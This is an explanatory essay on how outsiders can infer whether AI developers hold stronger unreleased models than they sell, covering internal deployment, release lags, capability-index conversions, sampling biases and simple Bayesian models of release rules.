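# Inferring whether AI developers hold stronger models than they release

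## How an AI model goes from training to release

Companies that build large AI models choose which ones outsiders may use, and when. At any time, the best model a customer can buy may be the best in existence, or it may be weaker than one that the same company, a rival or a government runs privately. The debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Outsiders would like to know whether a particular developer, on a particular date, has a better model than the one it sells, and if so, how much better and at which tasks.

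Public records show part of this process, and outsiders have to infer the rest. Acharya and Delaney explain in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that outsiders make the effort because unreleased models are the first to develop abilities useful for cyberattacks or designing biological weapons, and neither policymakers nor outside auditors can see the danger.

### From a training run to a product

A developer starts building a model with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The developer tracks progress through the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve and is sometimes reported on another scale as perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss also helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.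 Companies like Anthropic seldom share such figures. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked its loss privately since at least 2019 before its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the curve in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publication gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". During pretraining, a developer can therefore have good grounds to expect a stronger model while outsiders have no evidence of one.

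Post-training turns the raw model into something people can use. Most of the effort goes into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic or human grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developer saves snapshots during this process and tests them internally. Many are not intended for release. When Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered one unreleased Anthropic model, the company explained that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

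If the tests go well, staff start to work with the model. Internal deployment means use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not it is ever released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predict in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them. They also think it likely that companies will use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for the systems' whole service life. Internal deployment can begin before training ends. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical and safety document published with the model. Anthropic wrote there that it put several snapshots to provisional internal use "throughout late-stage training", and that a growing number of staff adopted them.

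Safety evaluation overlaps with these steps. The developer tests whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, whether it could automate AI research, and whether it might act against its instructions when the stakes are high. A few outsiders may get early access to run their own tests. Meanwhile, the company may already be using the model internally before anyone has decided whether to sell it.

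A restricted release gives only chosen outside organisations access to a model. A staged release widens access in steps, for example from testers to partners to everyone. A model is generally available when any customer can use it. In 2026 Anthropic said it used Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, heavily for coding and data generation inside the company, and offered it outside only to certain customers as a limited research preview.

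Mythos Preview was at that time a held-back model, meaning that it was more capable than its developer's best generally available model but was not generally available itself. Its developer had made its existence public; a held-back model whose existence has not been made public is called an undisclosed model. Outsiders cannot run the tests on a disclosed held-back model, but they know what to ask about. If the model is undisclosed, they have to rely on indirect signs even to work out what to ask.

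A strong model can also reach the public indirectly through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer could keep the stronger model for internal use and sell only the distilled model, which is cheaper to run. Anthropic's list of internal uses includes "data generation", which is consistent with this practice but does not establish it, because the phrase covers many other activities.

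The release lag is the time from a stated internal milestone to general availability. The milestone may be the end of training or the first internal use, and an estimate is hard to interpret unless it specifies which. For Opus 4.6, the lag is longer when measured from first internal use, because staff had snapshots before training finished. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public had access.

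The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between a developer's best internal model and its best generally available one on the same date. It widens while internal models improve and narrows when one of them is released. An accurate estimate made the week before a major release can therefore look badly wrong two weeks later.

### Four claims that people run together

"They have something better" can mean any of the following:

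- A stronger model exists.
- The stronger model is in routine internal use.
- The developer has not disclosed that it exists.
- It is stronger across the board, as opposed to stronger at one task.

Suppose a company called Halden sells a general model, H3. In March its researchers finish H4, which proves theorems that H3 cannot but writes worse code and makes more mistakes on everyday questions. Halden announces H4 the same week, publishes its scores, and says that customers will not get it. Halden then has a stronger model than the one it sells if strength is measured by theorem-proving, but H4 is not better in general, and Halden has not hidden it. Readers of the announcement cannot tell how widely H4 is used inside the company. Perhaps six mathematicians use it and everyone else at Halden works with H3.

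OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Acharya and Delaney point out that the company also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it kept this model internal for months. The model's existence was public knowledge, but its Olympiad result did not show whether it was better than GPT-5 at other tasks, such as drafting a contract.

Each claim needs its own evidence. One published proof or exceptional test score can support the claim that a developer has a stronger model for that kind of task. The claim that staff use the model routinely requires some account of their daily work, such as Anthropic's remark about Mythos Preview. The claim that the model is stronger across many tasks requires results from many kinds of test. Non-disclosure is harder to confirm, because a model is no longer undisclosed once its developer confirms that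 it exists. Until then, outsiders can only estimate how likely it is to exist.

### What "best" is measured by

Even with full access, two honest evaluators could disagree about which of a company's models is best, because the answer depends largely on the measure. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904. On Anthropic's internal capability index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. The difference comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which pretraining loss does not measure, so an outsider who saw only the loss curve would judge the two models equal.

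The broad measure of model ability that outsiders use most often is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI builds this single scale from 59 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and reports scores for 264 models. A statistical fit estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, based on which models did well on which benchmarks. Success on harder benchmarks is stronger evidence of general ability. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score.

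The index's scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of this time horizon.

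The trend in top scores can be used to convert a difference in points into months. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). At that rate, a difference of *d* points equals 12*d*/14 months, so seven points equal six months and one point equals a little under four weeks. The result depends heavily on the rate. At 6 points a year, the trend for models without this reasoning step, seven points would take fourteen months.

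Capability gaps expressed in months are imprecise, and a gap given as five months could be three or eight. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, a score of 162.5 with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8, so measurement error alone is almost three months on either side. Converting points to months adds more error. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the closed frontier by 8 points on average, and by four months. The formula would convert 8 points to nearly seven months. Part of the discrepancy may arise because progress is uneven, so a lag counted between actual releases need not match one calculated from a smooth line.

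Epoch AI cannot score a held-back model it has no results for, so the only scores available are those the developer computes. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Mythos Preview, interprets the rise in Anthropic's self-computed ECI scores as half a year or more of normal progress within two months. However, Anthropic used internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. The difference between two of Anthropic's scores is still informative, but subtracting an Epoch AI score from an Anthropic score is a mistake.

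The index also averages across fields, so a highly specialised model may get a low score despite great ability in its own field, as Epoch AI warns. The fictional H4 would be one such model. Developers can also tune models for well-known benchmarks, which inflates their scores.

Months are the right unit for measuring a developer's lead because the race is close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A held-back lead of seven points would be larger than the usual gap between the American companies, and no public ranking would show it.

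Which model is best also depends on how much computing power goes into each question. A reasoning model can think briefly or at length, and the person running it sets the limit. Epoch AI's records include Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking switched off and with up to 120,000 tokens (fragments of text) of thinking. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions that put more computation into each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scores about 161.7 on the ECI and plain GPT-5.5 about 158.7, a gap equal to two or three months of progress at the recent rate, though the error ranges overlap. A developer with its own data centres can use far more computation per question than any setting it sells allows, so some results that customers cannot reproduce may come from a model that has already been released.

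Safeguards also complicate the measurement. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that detect risky requests, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how these interfered with independent testing. When a request through the API, the interface most evaluators and programmers use, triggered a filter, the model refused unless the evaluator had switched on a fallback to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded that fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. Evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score, which tries to isolate Fable 5's own ability, and a "practical" score, which counts the refusals and substitutions a customer would encounter. Independent evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5, which had no public release. Part of an apparent capability gap between an internal model and a public one may be the effect of such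 filters, so comparing the underlying models requires holding the filters constant.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have unreleased models. Kaplan's post of 4 December includes Anthropic's loss and capability curves, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, identifies three unreleased internal models on them, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Pachocki's curve for OpenAI also ends with an unreleased model from November, although loss alone cannot show how good a finished product it would make. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. According to the summary in IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026),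 those sources say both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. It remains uncertain how large the gap is, which tasks it covers, and whether the two companies have anything further they have not mentioned. The evidence for Google DeepMind is less clear. Epoch AI's data mark its AI co-mathematician, a system from May 2026, as unreleased, but a mathematics system is weak evidence about general models. The question remains open for xAI and Meta, for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and for governments, above all those of the United States and China.

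### Two opposite inferences

People tend to draw one of two conclusions from an impressive new release. Some infer that the developer must have a better model, since by the day a model goes on sale its developer has usually had months to work on the next one. Others infer that the released model must be the developer's best, because they think a company in a tight race is unlikely to sell its second-strongest product.

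By May 2026 there was a counterexample to the second inference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8, a model on general sale, did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The first inference is harder to refute, though a successor in training is not yet a stronger model and may never become one. Developers also sometimes pause or delay training. OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, and Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. But Anthropic's curve already included the stronger November model, so a developer that has stopped pretraining can still hold a better model than it sells.

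## How far internal models have been ahead of public ones

For a few past models, both an internal milestone and a release date are public. Outsiders can use the time between the two as a starting estimate of the gap for models they haven't heard about yet. The estimate is rough because there are few cases and the developers chose which dates to mention.

| Model | Milestone | General availability | Lag |
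|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ended, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, about January to April 2024 | 20 June 2024; revised version 22 October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| o3 | Results announced, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 4 months |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Result announced, 19 July 2025 | Matched by another developer's public model, 27 November 2025 | 4 months |
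| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted release, April 2026 | Through a successor, Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Restricted release, September 2026 | Same announcement, as Claude Fable 5.1 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not established | 2026 | Unknown |

The release dates for GPT-4, Sonnet and Fable 5 come from Epoch AI, as do both dates for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

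### How the milestone changes the lag

The starting point for measuring the lag differs in almost every row. Counting from the end of pretraining usually gives the longest available lag, and counting from an announcement gives the shortest.

The seven-month lag for GPT-4 starts at the end of pretraining, so it includes all of the model's post-training. Pistillo's six-month figure starts when the model was available inside OpenAI. Counting from the end of post-training would shorten the lag further, because OpenAI spent much of that period making the model safer and better at following instructions.

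The four-month gap for o3 starts at its public announcement. The model already existed by then, so four months is a minimum. The gap for the Olympiad model is also a minimum, for the same reason.

The two-month lag for Mythos Preview is counted from its restricted release. Anthropic must have tested the model before giving it to outsiders, so counting from first internal use would make the lag longer. The count ends with the launch of a successor, Claude Fable 5, because customers got that model instead of Mythos Preview. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) covered the launch of Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5.

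The next pair of models had no lag from restricted release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general sale and Mythos 5.1 only to members of trusted access programmes. The zero lag doesn't show how long Anthropic's staff had the model before September.

Calculating the lag for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also restricted at first, requires the date when training ended or internal use began. The nearest substitute is an outsider's guess. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commentary, gw (2026) puts five to six months between an OpenAI model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra. That is the gap between two model generations, not the time either model waited for release.

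### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculation

The Sonnet row has the widest range, which comes entirely from one sentence in Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*: "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model had come out the previous week, and Epoch AI dates R1 to 20 January 2025, so he was writing at the end of that month. Counting back 9-12 months gives late January to late April 2024. The programmer Simon Willison also converted the range to roughly January to April 2024.

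Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and a revised one in October. That gives four possible lags, rounded to the nearest month:

| Version | Training 9 months before the essay | Training 12 months before the essay |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 2 months | 5 months |
| October 2024 | 6 months | 9 months |

Amodei probably means the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because elsewhere in the essay he says the model came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. On that reading, the lag is two to five months.

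The October reading also makes the release order hard to explain. Epoch AI scores the October version at 134.3 on the ECI and the June version at 130.0. If the October version had been complete by April, Anthropic would have launched the weaker of two finished models in June and held back the better one for four more months. It seems more likely that any training the October version had by April was pretraining it shared with the June version, and that Anthropic improved it afterwards. Still, Amodei was comparing Sonnet with DeepSeek's models in January 2025, when the October version was current, so the longer lags remain possible.

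"Conducted 9-12 months ago" is also ambiguous. Amodei may have given a range because he was unsure of the date or unwilling to give it exactly, or he may have meant that training began twelve months earlier and finished nine months earlier. On the second reading, training ended in late April, two months before the June release. Amodei also doesn't say whether "training" includes post-training. If it does, two months would be an ordinary testing period, but if he meant only pretraining, two months would be very fast compared with GPT-4.

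### The 2025 Olympiad model

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. It worked under the contestants' conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools. It wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and three former medallists graded them.

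Wei also said that GPT-5 was coming soon but was a different model, and that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Acharya and Delaney treated the gap between the two models as typical of a growing pattern in which companies keep internal systems "considerably ahead" of their public ones.

A public model matched the result on 27 November 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised open-weight model that also solved five of the six problems. The public had therefore waited a little over four months for the ability, and got it from a competitor.

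It is harder to say when OpenAI's own customers got a model that matched the one behind the July Olympiad announcement. Epoch AI's ECI scores for the company's general models barely changed that autumn, from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August to 150.3 for GPT-5 Pro in October and 149.6 for GPT-5.1 in November. GPT-5.2 then reached 153.3 on 11 December, nearly five months after the announcement. That timing fits "several months", but the ECI averages over many fields, so a jump in it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 wrote proofs as well as the July model did.

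Wei called the July model experimental, which makes it doubtful that OpenAI's staff would have preferred it to GPT-5 for everyday work.

### How often a stronger model exists

If a developer releases a model every *I* months, each better than the last, and uses each one internally for *L* months before release, then *L* and *I* determine the probability that, on a randomly chosen day, it has a better model than any it has released.

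If a developer releases a model every three months (*I* = 3) and its staff start using each one two months before release (*L* = 2), a stronger internal model exists for two months in every three, or about 67% of the time. For example, if releases fall on 1 January and 1 April, staff start using the April model on 1 February. The best internal model is the public one in January, but a stronger one exists in February and March.

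In general the share is *L*/*I* as long as *L* is shorter than *I*. Once *L* equals or exceeds *I*, staff start on the next model no later than the day the current one goes on sale, and a stronger model always exists. Both cases fit in one expression:

share of time = min(1, *L*/*I*)

The interval between releases matters as much as the lag, and recent intervals have been short. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March, GPT-5.5 on 23 April and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, an average interval of 1.7 months. Anthropic released Opus models every two months on average, from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026. With a two-month lag, the rule gives a share of 100% for both companies.

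The same rule gives a very different result for 2023. Fourteen months separated GPT-4 from GPT-4o, OpenAI's next major model. If OpenAI had GPT-4o for seven months before releasing it, as it had GPT-4, a model stronger than the public one would have existed for only half of that time. The chance that a company is using a better model internally can therefore rise even as the lag shrinks, provided that the time between releases shrinks by a larger proportion.

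The rule depends on regular releases, and real schedules are uneven. The intervals between those five OpenAI releases range from 28 to 77 days, so with a fixed two-month lag, OpenAI would have had nothing better in use internally for a couple of weeks after releasing GPT-5.5. The rule also counts any improvement, however small. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2 and GPT-5.4 at 156.5, a difference well within the error ranges. For most purposes, an outsider in February 2026 would have been right to ignore the upcoming release of GPT-5.4. A developer can also sell a model it knows is weaker than its best, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, which contradicts the rule's assumption that each release is the best model to date.

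### From months to points

At Epoch AI's recent rate of 14 points a year, a lag of *L* months corresponds to 14*L*/12 points on the ECI, so three months is 3.5 points and seven months is about 8. The rate is the least reliable input, so it helps to compare the results under several rates.

| Lag | 6 points a year (before reasoning models) | 14 points a year (since September 2024) | 29 points a year (Anthropic's recent trend, on its own index) |
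|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 months | 2.5 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| 7 months | 3.5 | 8.2 | 16.9 |

The last column uses a figure from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's models with several alternative trend lines. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's are separate scales, but they give similar scores for older models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 from the recent exchange between the two companies, while Epoch AI has them at about 129 and 147. It is unknown whether the scales still agree for the newest models, so the last column is best treated as a high case.

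Even an accurate industry-wide rate of progress can mislead about individual companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread that now extends to late 2026, separates the ECI trend by company. It finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. If this is right, a three-month lag at Anthropic amounted to about half as many ECI points in early 2025 as in early 2026. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

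The conversion also assumes that ability rises smoothly, when in practice it rises in steps. The assumption works well for OpenAI's o3. Between o3's announcement in December 2024 and its release in April 2025, the company's best public model was o1, which scored 142.7. The version of o3 it eventually released scored 147.1, which is 4.4 points higher. At 14 points a year, the predicted gain over just under four months is 4.5 points.

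Assuming a steady rate of progress badly underestimates the gap for GPT-4. Epoch AI scores the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 113.0. While OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 for release, it therefore had a model that would end up about 13 points ahead of what the public could use. A seven-month lag at that period's rate of progress predicts a gap of only 3.5 points. The error ranges on these early scores extend several points in each direction, but that is not enough to account for the difference. When a developer's next model belongs to a new generation, the lag is a poor guide to the gap, and the size of the previous generational step is a better one.

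However, the average lead over a long period does not depend on the interval between releases. In the steady pipeline, each release adds the yearly rate multiplied by the interval, so a three-month interval at 14 points a year gives steps of 3.5 points. If *L* is two months, the internal lead is 3.5 points for two thirds of the time and zero for the rest. This averages 2.3 points, which matches the table's figure for a two-month lag. Longer intervals make the leads larger but proportionally less frequent.

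The size of a lead may also depend on the task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of ability. Three of them, including the ECI, showed acceleration, and the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML, showed none. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A seven-month lead may therefore mean an eight-point difference in mathematics and a considerably smaller one in work that is hard to grade.

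### When progress speeds up

If the public always gets the models that staff had *L* months ago, the capability gap equals the progress the company made internally in the last *L* months. The gap stays constant if progress is steady but grows if progress accelerates, even though the delay is the same and the company is no more secretive than before.

The clearest numbers for such an acceleration come from OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's figures, and METR analysed them two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used the scores of 13 models on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and about 0.156 a year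 afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. They plotted OpenAI's unreleased model but left it out of the fit, so the steeper line does not depend on it.

With a constant lag of three months, the gap in loss between internal and public models would be about 0.006 (0.022 × 3/12) under the old trend and 0.039 under the new one. The gap would take three months after the break to reach its new level. One month in, for example, the three-month window would contain one month of fast progress and two of slow progress.

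Pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's lead over its own products is now seven times larger in ability. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period in which the company's ECI score rose by 27 points. Loss would have been a poor measure of how far ahead the internal models were during those years. Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that other training methods mostly "harness" intelligence already created by pretraining. If so, a lead in loss should become a lead in ability later. That is plausible, but the length of the delay remains unclear.

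The broader indices have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, describes a METR note of 5 December that tries to explain why. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer. It says that it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

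Some people doubt that the acceleration is real or that it will last. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits the set of test text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, which may have affected the older scores.

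gw accepts the data and offers a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud in much those terms. On this account OpenAI was catching up, with computing power it already had, and the pace should fall back once it has done so. The gap between internal and public models would widen for some months and then narrow again as the stronger models reached customers. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. A few months of further data from OpenAI would help to settle the matter, and so would comparable figures from a company that had not fallen behind.

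For a current estimate, 14 points a year is still the safest rate to assume for the industry as a whole, though there is a serious possibility that Anthropic's rate is higher. OpenAI's loss figures are a reason to raise the upper end of the range.

### Whether lags have lengthened

Acharya and Delaney wrote in 2025 that companies were "increasingly" keeping much stronger systems to themselves. The dated cases neither confirm nor refute this. GPT-4, the oldest case, has the longest well-established lag, but that lag is measured from the end of pretraining, and no later model has a firm date for that milestone. The two lags measured from an announcement, for o3 and the Olympiad model, are both about four months. Those measured from a restricted release are two months and zero. Most of the difference between GPT-4's seven months and Mythos Preview's two could therefore come from the choice of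 milestone rather than from shrinking lags.

The pattern that Acharya and Delaney describe could be real even if the lag between internal and public models has not changed. Faster releases make it more likely that a developer holds a stronger unreleased model on a given day, and faster progress widens the capability gap between that model and the public one.

A more serious problem is that the comparison includes a model only if its developer released it, or something equivalent, and revealed when it was finished. Suppose a company finishes five models and releases three of them after two, three and four months, while the other two are still unreleased eight months after they were finished. The average lag of the released models is three months, but the average wait across all five is already at least five months and still rising. Statisticians call this censoring, and here it removes the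 longest waits, which outsiders most want to know about.

Amodei wrote in the same 2025 essay that AI companies sometimes use spare chips on bigger models that still need work or a second attempt. Willison recalls rumours from that period that Anthropic had made Claude 3.5 Sonnet by distilling a larger, unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus. Amodei denied that training Sonnet had involved any larger or more expensive model. This does not rule out a larger model built for another purpose.

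Giving outsiders access does not fully solve the problem either, because they may be unable to publish what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Details of a strong unreleased model would fit that description, so the redacted evidence is unlikely to be a random sample of what METR saw.

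Other biases can make internal models look further ahead than they are. A developer may be more willing to give a date when a long delay reflects well on it, as GPT-4's months of safety work did for OpenAI, than when the wait was a routine three weeks. An unreleased model can also be unremarkable. On METR's graph of Anthropic's models, dprkay found two unreleased models with the same dates as public ones and took them to be different versions built on the same pretraining. They differ from their public counterparts by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate.

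## Whether a strong release implies something stronger in reserve

Outsiders can use past lags to roughly estimate a developer's capability gap before any particular launch. When the developer then releases an unusually strong model, outsiders have to decide whether to raise that estimate, lower it, or keep it the same.

Another reason to infer a stronger model in reserve from a strong launch is that a company that has just released the best model in the world is evidently good at making models, so the successor it is already working on should be good too. The opposite inference also has further support, since a better model earns more and a developer with one ready would sell it.

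Both arguments depend on unstated assumptions about how the developer decides what to release. They also conflate two quantities that can change independently.

### The hidden level and the gap

A developer's hidden level is the ability of its best internal model, and its public level is the ability of its best generally available model. The capability gap is the hidden level minus the public level.

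Suppose outsiders expect Halden, the fictional company, to score 165 on the ECI with its next release. They think its internal models run three months ahead, which is 3.5 points at 14 points a year, so they put its hidden level at 168.5. Halden then releases a model that scores 170. If outsiders still believe in the three-month lead, their estimate of the hidden level rises to 173.5, but their estimate of the gap stays at 3.5 points.

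A strong release can lower the estimated gap between the hidden and public levels. The public level may be higher than expected because Halden's research went well or because Halden held back less than usual, and outsiders see only the combined effect. Suppose their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 points for the hidden level and 2 points for the gap. The best estimate then divides the surprise in proportion to the variances, 16 and 4. A release five points stronger than expected raises the estimated hidden level by four points and lowers the estimated gap by one.

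The estimated gap between a company's released and internal models rises if the release is evidence that the company is improving faster than outsiders thought, because the same delay before release then covers more progress. So people who see an impressive model and conclude that its developer has a stronger one internally are usually right, but they need a further argument to conclude that the gap is unusually large.

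### Four release rules

That further argument has to come from the developer's release rule. Four simple rules cover most of the possibilities.

| Release rule | Public level | What outsiders can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Release the best model as soon as it is ready | The hidden level of a few months ago | The gap is whatever the company has gained since then |
| Release just enough to beat rivals | The hidden level or the rivals' best plus a margin, whichever is lower | A release that beats rivals sets a minimum for the hidden level; one that falls short equals it |
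| Release nothing above a danger threshold *T* | The hidden level or *T*, whichever is lower | A release at *T* sets a minimum for the hidden level; one below *T* equals it |
| Release only what is cheap enough to serve | The best model below a cost limit | Very little, whether the release is strong or weak |

If a company releases each model as soon as it is ready, the gap depends on how long testing and preparation take, not on how strong the release is. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, thinks companies now behave roughly like this because competition forces them to. Buck's median guess is that working inside a frontier company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That figure covers everything useful for safety work, including how companies train their models and how their managers behave, so it is not an estimate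 of the capability gap, but it is consistent with lags of a few months rather than a year.

If a company releases just enough to beat its rivals, outsiders can learn more from a weaker release than from a stronger one. Say the best rival model scores 168 and Halden likes to lead by two points. If Halden releases a model at 170, outsiders learn only that its hidden level is at least 170. If it releases one at 166, they can conclude that 166 is the best it has, because it would have beaten the rival if it could.

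Under this rule, a company with a reserve could answer a rival's launch within days, while a company without one would first have to finish training a model. Quick replies are therefore evidence of a reserve, but only weak evidence at the current pace of releases. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put the average interval between releases by OpenAI and Anthropic since late 2025 at 51 days in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. At that pace, about one launch in seven would come within a week of the previous one by chance.

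The danger-threshold rule gives the clearest case for a hidden reserve. Suppose outsiders think Halden's hidden level is equally likely to be anywhere from 160 to 180, and they know that it releases nothing above *T* = 170. The public level is then

public level = min(hidden level, 170)

If Halden releases a model at 165, its hidden level is also 165 and the gap is zero. If it releases one at 170, the hidden level is between 170 and 180, with an average of 175. Before the release, the expected gap was 2.5 points, because no gap and a gap averaging five points were equally likely. A release at 170 doubles the expected gap to five points, or a little over four months of progress.

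The same example gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that Halden has a model scoring at least 175, and the evidence is a release at 170. If the hypothesis is true, the release is certain. If it is false, the hidden level lies between 160 and 175, and the chance of the release is one in three. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, which raises the probability of the hypothesis from 25% to 50%.

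Outsiders seldom know the threshold so precisely. Suppose they think *T* is equally likely to be anywhere from 165 to 175, whatever the hidden level is, and Halden releases a model at 168. Perhaps its best model is at 168 and the threshold is higher, or the threshold is 168 and Halden has something better. With these figures, the chance that the threshold held Halden back is 63%. If it did, the hidden level averages 174, which is 6 points above the release, so the expected gap across both cases is 0.63 × 6, or 3.8 points. A release at 164 would still show there was no gap, because the threshold cannot be that low.

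A threshold would also show in a company's releases over time. If they stay at the same level while rivals move past, the company has either stalled or reached the limit it set for release, and evidence of continued internal progress would favour the second explanation. In practice, companies set such limits on dangerous abilities rather than average scores, and they can raise them by adding safeguards, as Anthropic did when it sold Fable 5.1 with stronger filters than Mythos 5.1. When a company raises its limit, a large reserve can reach customers in a single launch.

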